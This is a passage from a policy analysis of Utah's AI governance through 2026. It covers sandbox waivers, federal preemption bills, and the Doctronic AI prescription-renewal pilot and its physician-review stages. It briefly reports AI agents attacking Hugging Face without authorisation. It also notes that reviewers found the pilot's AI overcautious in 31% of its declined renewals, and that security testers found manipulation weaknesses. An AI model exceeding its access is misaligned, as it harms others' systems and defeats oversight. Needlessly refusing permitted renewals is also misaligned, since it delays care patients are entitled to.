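Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican in the US House, wants Congress to adopt his state's sandbox approach, according to KSL's *Rep. Kennedy*. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said a federal version might reconcile state laws with the administration's plans while keeping consumer protection. He also warned against replacing state laws with something "much weaker". Earlier, in September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary relief from federal rules.

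Kennedy's idea resembles what Busse asked for in June 2025, but a federal sandbox carries a risk that Utah's does not. A company with a Utah agreement must still obey federal law, and its mistakes mostly affect people in one state. A federal waiver could cover the whole country. If Congress also preempted state AI laws, the company might have no AI-specific rules left to follow, in which case the sandbox would amount to deregulation.

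Congress could reduce that risk by copying Utah's safeguards along with its waivers. A bill that copied only the waivers would serve innovation but not Busse's other two objectives.

### Frontier models and the limits of consumer law

In September 2026 the dispute moved from chatbots to the most powerful models. AI agents from OpenAI had attacked the machine learning platform Hugging Face without authorisation, and the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a global slowdown. On September 14, Cox published an open letter asking Congress for a national framework for frontier AI, KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* reported. He wanted:

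- mandatory reporting of safety incidents
- protection for employees who raise concerns
- independent evaluations of the most advanced models
- a block on selling necessary components to China

Cox said he was not asking for a moratorium on AI. The same day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and "High IQ" president. Gehrke (2026) reports in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that Trump also called concerns about AI a "HOAX".

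The September letter includes some detail that the December op-ed lacked about what the federal government should do, though only Governor Cox signed it. In it, Cox also asks Congress to protect whistleblowers nationwide. Utah's HB 286 included whistleblower protection too, which the White House had opposed in February.

A day after the letter, Boyd told a committee of Utah legislators that his office was not recommending an "extinction threat plan". He said it was "not unreasonable" to think that entities far more capable than humans would be dangerous, but "the capabilities are not there right now", KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?* reported. When Representative Ken Ivory asked why he wasn't more worried, Boyd answered that such an outcome was probably far enough away that nobody yet knew how to prepare for it. He suggested that lawmakers consider protecting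 whistleblowers and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities.

Boyd prefers transparency because, he said, the recent hacking incidents involved advanced models that the public could not use, and no one knew whether companies had disclosed every problem. Utah's approach has a gap in such cases. Consumer law depends on a business dealing with a customer, but when a developer's unreleased model attacks another company's computers, there may be no customer, false promise or licensed service. The developer has not asked Utah for an exemption either, so the state has no agreement through which to demand reports.

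Studying a problem before writing a narrow rule is reasonable when the first cases are bad but limited, as with a misleading chatbot. It is a poor plan when the first case would be a catastrophe, and a $2,500 fine would do little to prevent one. Busse's complaint about social media supports acting earlier on such harms. But Utah's Department of Commerce, a licensing and consumer protection agency, is badly placed to evaluate frontier models, which is a good reason to give the work to the federal government. Until Congress acts, though, that arrangement leaves Utahns with neither federal protection nor a state law like HB 286.

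### Preemption in December 2026

By the end of November 2026, no federal statute had preempted state AI laws. The administration had issued the executive order and its March framework, which sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

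The leading bill in Congress is narrower than the moratorium. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require frontier developers to manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with duties that vary by developer size.

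The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that states would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses and people that use AI, and their protections for minors. Utah would probably keep its existing laws almost intact, along with its power to waive its own licensing rules. The act would probably block a revived HB 286, because publishing a safety plan is a form of risk transparency. It would probably also block Boyd's suggestion that Utah make companies report what their models can do.

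On November 19, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption," which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Her version has better prospects in the next Congress because Democrats will control both chambers from January, although Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change. With a federal floor, Utah could pass a stricter HB 286 and keep it, as long as whoever applies the test agrees that it protects people more than the federal law.

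## 2026: public trust, prescription pilots and AI companions

In early 2026, while Utah's legislature was considering HB 286, Busse said that AI faced a "political crisis". She said in *The trust factor* that "anxiety has actually overcome excitement" among Americans, and that "there's going to be a massive backlash" if people do not trust the technology.

This changes the role of safety in her argument. Her 2024 objectives set innovation and protection side by side, which leaves room to trade one for the other. Even in January 2026, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, she praised a "vital balance" between the two. But if a backlash is likely, weak safeguards help innovation only briefly. A company releases its product sooner, the product hurts someone, and voters demand rules that stop careful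 companies along with careless ones. Each company benefits from rushing its own product, but the lost trust hurts the whole industry, so the state has a reason to step in.

Busse is right about public opinion. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the figures were 37% and 18%.

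Her prediction is harder to support. TikTok, Meta and Snap are still in business despite Utah's lawsuits, so public anger at a technology doesn't reliably stop it. People may also trust a dangerous product until its harms become public, and a company that only wanted to avoid a backlash could concentrate on the harms that make news and neglect those that rarely do, such as bias in a hiring tool.

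### The Pro-Human AI Initiative

Cox launched the Pro-Human AI Initiative in December 2025, after Busse's department and the Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity spent the autumn consulting AI specialists. *About the Initiative* sets out two principles. AI must be "human-guided", meaning people can understand it, stay in control and hold someone accountable for it. It must also be "human-enhancing", meaning it expands what people can do.

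The initiative began with six areas of work: public protection, the workforce, industry, research, education and the state's own use of AI. Its description of public protection starts with "regulatory relief that supports innovation" before mentioning guardrails, an odd order for a programme meant to win public trust.

Busse and Jefferson Moss chair the task force that coordinates this work. According to the Pro-Human AI Initiative, the other nine members run state agencies, schools and universities, or come from the legislature, a technology company and a computer science department. None represents a patient or consumer group, although Busse's department enforces consumer law.

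Some Utahns want more say in AI policy. In September 2026, 40 of them met for two days to draft advice, Deseret News' *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026) reported. Of this group, which was not a representative sample, 95% backed a public website listing AI policies, proposed projects and upcoming votes. One participant asked politicians to learn "from experts, not from lobbyists". Their complaint was partly about officials, so safer products alone would not satisfy them.

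### Deepfakes and AI companions

The initiative backed two bills in the 2026 session. HB 276, on deepfakes, became law. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, it lets people act against someone who uses AI to make intimate images of them without consent, and it requires provenance data showing whether a picture came from a camera or a computer.

HB 438 would have added protections for users of AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. It probably failed. The office does not list it among the recent laws it has supported, and in September Boyd was still working with legislators on how chatbots could help or harm children. If the bill did fail, Utah has acted on deepfakes but has no specific law on AI companions, the product most closely tied to the fears Busse describes. HB 452 covers a companion only if it also counts as a mental health chatbot.

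### How the Doctronic pilot works

The main test of Busse's view is a pilot in which AI from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions. Boyd, Doctronic's chief executive Matt Pavelle and Mark Steinagel, who directs the Division of Professional Licensing, signed the contract in October 2025. The contract is publicly available as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

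A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. It then asks her whether the drug is working and whether she has had side effects, takes other medicines, has allergies or has been ill recently. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise it passes her to a physician. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

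The licensing division agreed not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice. It also waived some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. It promised not to discipline a provider whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. That promise seems to conflict with the office's public statement that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

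The contract bars Doctronic from selling user data or using it for advertising, even after removing users' names. This ban addresses the business model that Busse blames for the harms of social media.

The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* also describes pain medicines as excluded, but the contract's list includes ibuprofen and celecoxib.

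Physicians' review was to loosen in three stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Accounts of the first threshold differ. The signed contract sets it at 250 patients, as KSL reported. The office now describes it as 250 prescriptions in total, and JD Supra gives it as 250 renewals per drug class. The difference matters because one patient may renew several drugs, and Pavelle says many patients do.

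The office has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines moves to the next stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, if most patients were renewing blood pressure pills, the AI could have gained more freedom to renew blood thinners after physicians had checked very few blood thinner renewals.

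### Is the AI more thorough than a physician?

Busse thinks the AI would "probably be more thorough" than physicians because it asks questions they often skip. Doctors object that a renewal should be a fresh clinical decision. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing physicians, wrote that each refill requires reassessment and that patients who don't get it may stay on outdated treatment for years.

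Busse was comparing the AI with what physicians actually do, not with the good practice the board described. The office's memorandum supports her on that narrower point. It notes that clinics often process renewals in a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of a drug on file without the prescriber's approval.

Asking more questions does not necessarily give the AI more information, because it cannot examine patients and may not see their test results or hospital notes. The memorandum acknowledges that such records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what this pilot does.

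There is little direct evidence for Busse's claim. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes, some of which mentioned fuller medical histories. Doctronic's best-known figure, that its treatment plans match physicians' 99% of the time, comes from a study Pavelle co-authored of 500 urgent-care visits. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing a heart drug, and matching physicians' plans does not show that the AI is more thorough than they are.

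Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, as judged by Doctronic's physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

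The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because only disputed renewals got a second opinion. The 91% figure is more informative, and it may be about as high as agreement can go. In slides for the board, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. However, the reviewers judged renewals on the information the AI had collected. If it failed to ask about a symptom, a physician reading its notes might approve the same mistake.

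When the AI declined to renew a prescription, reviewers thought it overcautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients whose renewals were wrongly delayed, but the agreement figures come from the system before any tuning, so physicians would need to check it again.

### The board's objection and the state's reply

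The medical board learned of the pilot only after it had launched. On April 20, 2026, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Steinagel and Boyd refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that physicians were still approving every refill, that medical specialists had vetted the plan, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

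That was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April. It is much weaker evidence about the later stages, when prescriptions go out before a physician has seen them. The American College of Physicians argued in a letter to the board's chair that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The office can end the pilot at any time, but its officials have to notice a problem first.

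In response to the criticism, the office set up a working group with the board and began an independent evaluation. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and the painkiller ingredient butalbital from the list. In May it proposed screening questions, physician visits and laboratory results for patients on certain blood thinners, and blood tests for those on the diuretic chlorthalidone.

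Those proposals undercut the office's reasoning elsewhere in the same memorandum. It declined to require access to patients' health records, partly because the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most, yet several drugs on the list evidently needed test results. The office's stronger reason was that a strict requirement could shut out the people the pilot might help most, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who refuse both why.

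Liability was also poorly settled at launch. Doctronic's public terms stated that it could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office did not ask the company to delete the malpractice disclaimer and lift the cap for renewals until May, months after patients had begun using the service. The state's slides for the board list updated terms among the improvements.

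An injured patient may not know who is liable. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, called the contract murky on this point. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), she said courts had not decided whether the company behind an AI has the responsibility that a signing doctor normally would. Doctronic says its malpractice insurance covers its AI.

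Outside security testers found weaknesses that people deliberately trying to manipulate the system might exploit. The office replied that its safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that firm limits block prescriptions for controlled substances. At the time, a physician also reviewed the AI's prescriptions before they reached the pharmacy, but that review is due to end.

Federal law is a further uncertainty. Utah cannot waive it, so the pilot depends partly on the US Food and Drug Administration not intervening. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

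### From refills to new prescriptions

Utah has expanded the programme without waiting for Doctronic's later stages. Legion Health's pilot covers only refills of psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, and August AI also renews prescriptions. In October 2026 the office signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

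In Nolla Health's pilot, announced the same month, the AI diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions. Unlike an AI that only refills drugs a physician has already chosen, it could misdiagnose a patient. To limit the harm from mistakes, the office allows it to prescribe only treatments applied to the skin and requires it to turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The age limit excludes many people with acne.

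Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that physicians approve every Nolla prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then check a weekly sample. The office instead describes the last stage as a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases.

These thresholds are lower than Doctronic's, but the conditions around them are tighter. Two physicians must independently approve each early prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that its rules require it to stop. A severe reaction must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and it returns the whole service to full physician review. One hundred patients may be a sensible start for a skin cream but would be a poor basis for releasing an AI to prescribe heart drugs.

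### What the pilots are too small to detect

The pilots can measure how often physicians agree with the AI, how often patients ask for a human and how long a renewal takes. They should also reveal common mistakes, but rare harm is much harder to find.

If the AI seriously harmed one patient in every thousand, the chance of seeing no cases would be about 78% among Doctronic's first 250 patients, 61% among Nolla's first 500, and 29% among Doctronic's first 1,250. As a rule of thumb, if nobody in a group of *n* patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For 250 patients that is 1.2%, which would be alarming for a routine refill.

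Even these figures are right only if every harm comes to light. Doctronic must report any bad outcome it "becomes aware" of, but a patient who bleeds while taking a blood thinner will probably go to a hospital, where staff may not think to tell the company. The office's statement that it had received no reports of serious incidents after three months is therefore only mildly reassuring. By Busse's own argument, this gap in reporting is a serious weakness, because a harm discovered only after thousands of people rely on the AI is the kind most likely to cause a backlash.

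Benefits are difficult to measure too. The office hopes that easier renewals will stop people from running out of medicine, a problem that its memorandum links to about 125,000 US deaths a year. But the office acknowledges in the memorandum that people who choose an AI service may differ from those who don't, and the contract requires no comparison group. The state could compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed the same drugs in the usual way, and follow both groups through hospital and pharmacy records.

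The Foundation for American Innovation supports the sandbox but says that exempting one company at a time invites favouritism and takes a lot of paperwork. It wants Utah to move towards exempting any company that meets a performance benchmark. Better measurement would also help here, because if the benchmark were agreement with physicians, a company could meet it without anyone knowing how often its patients come to harm.
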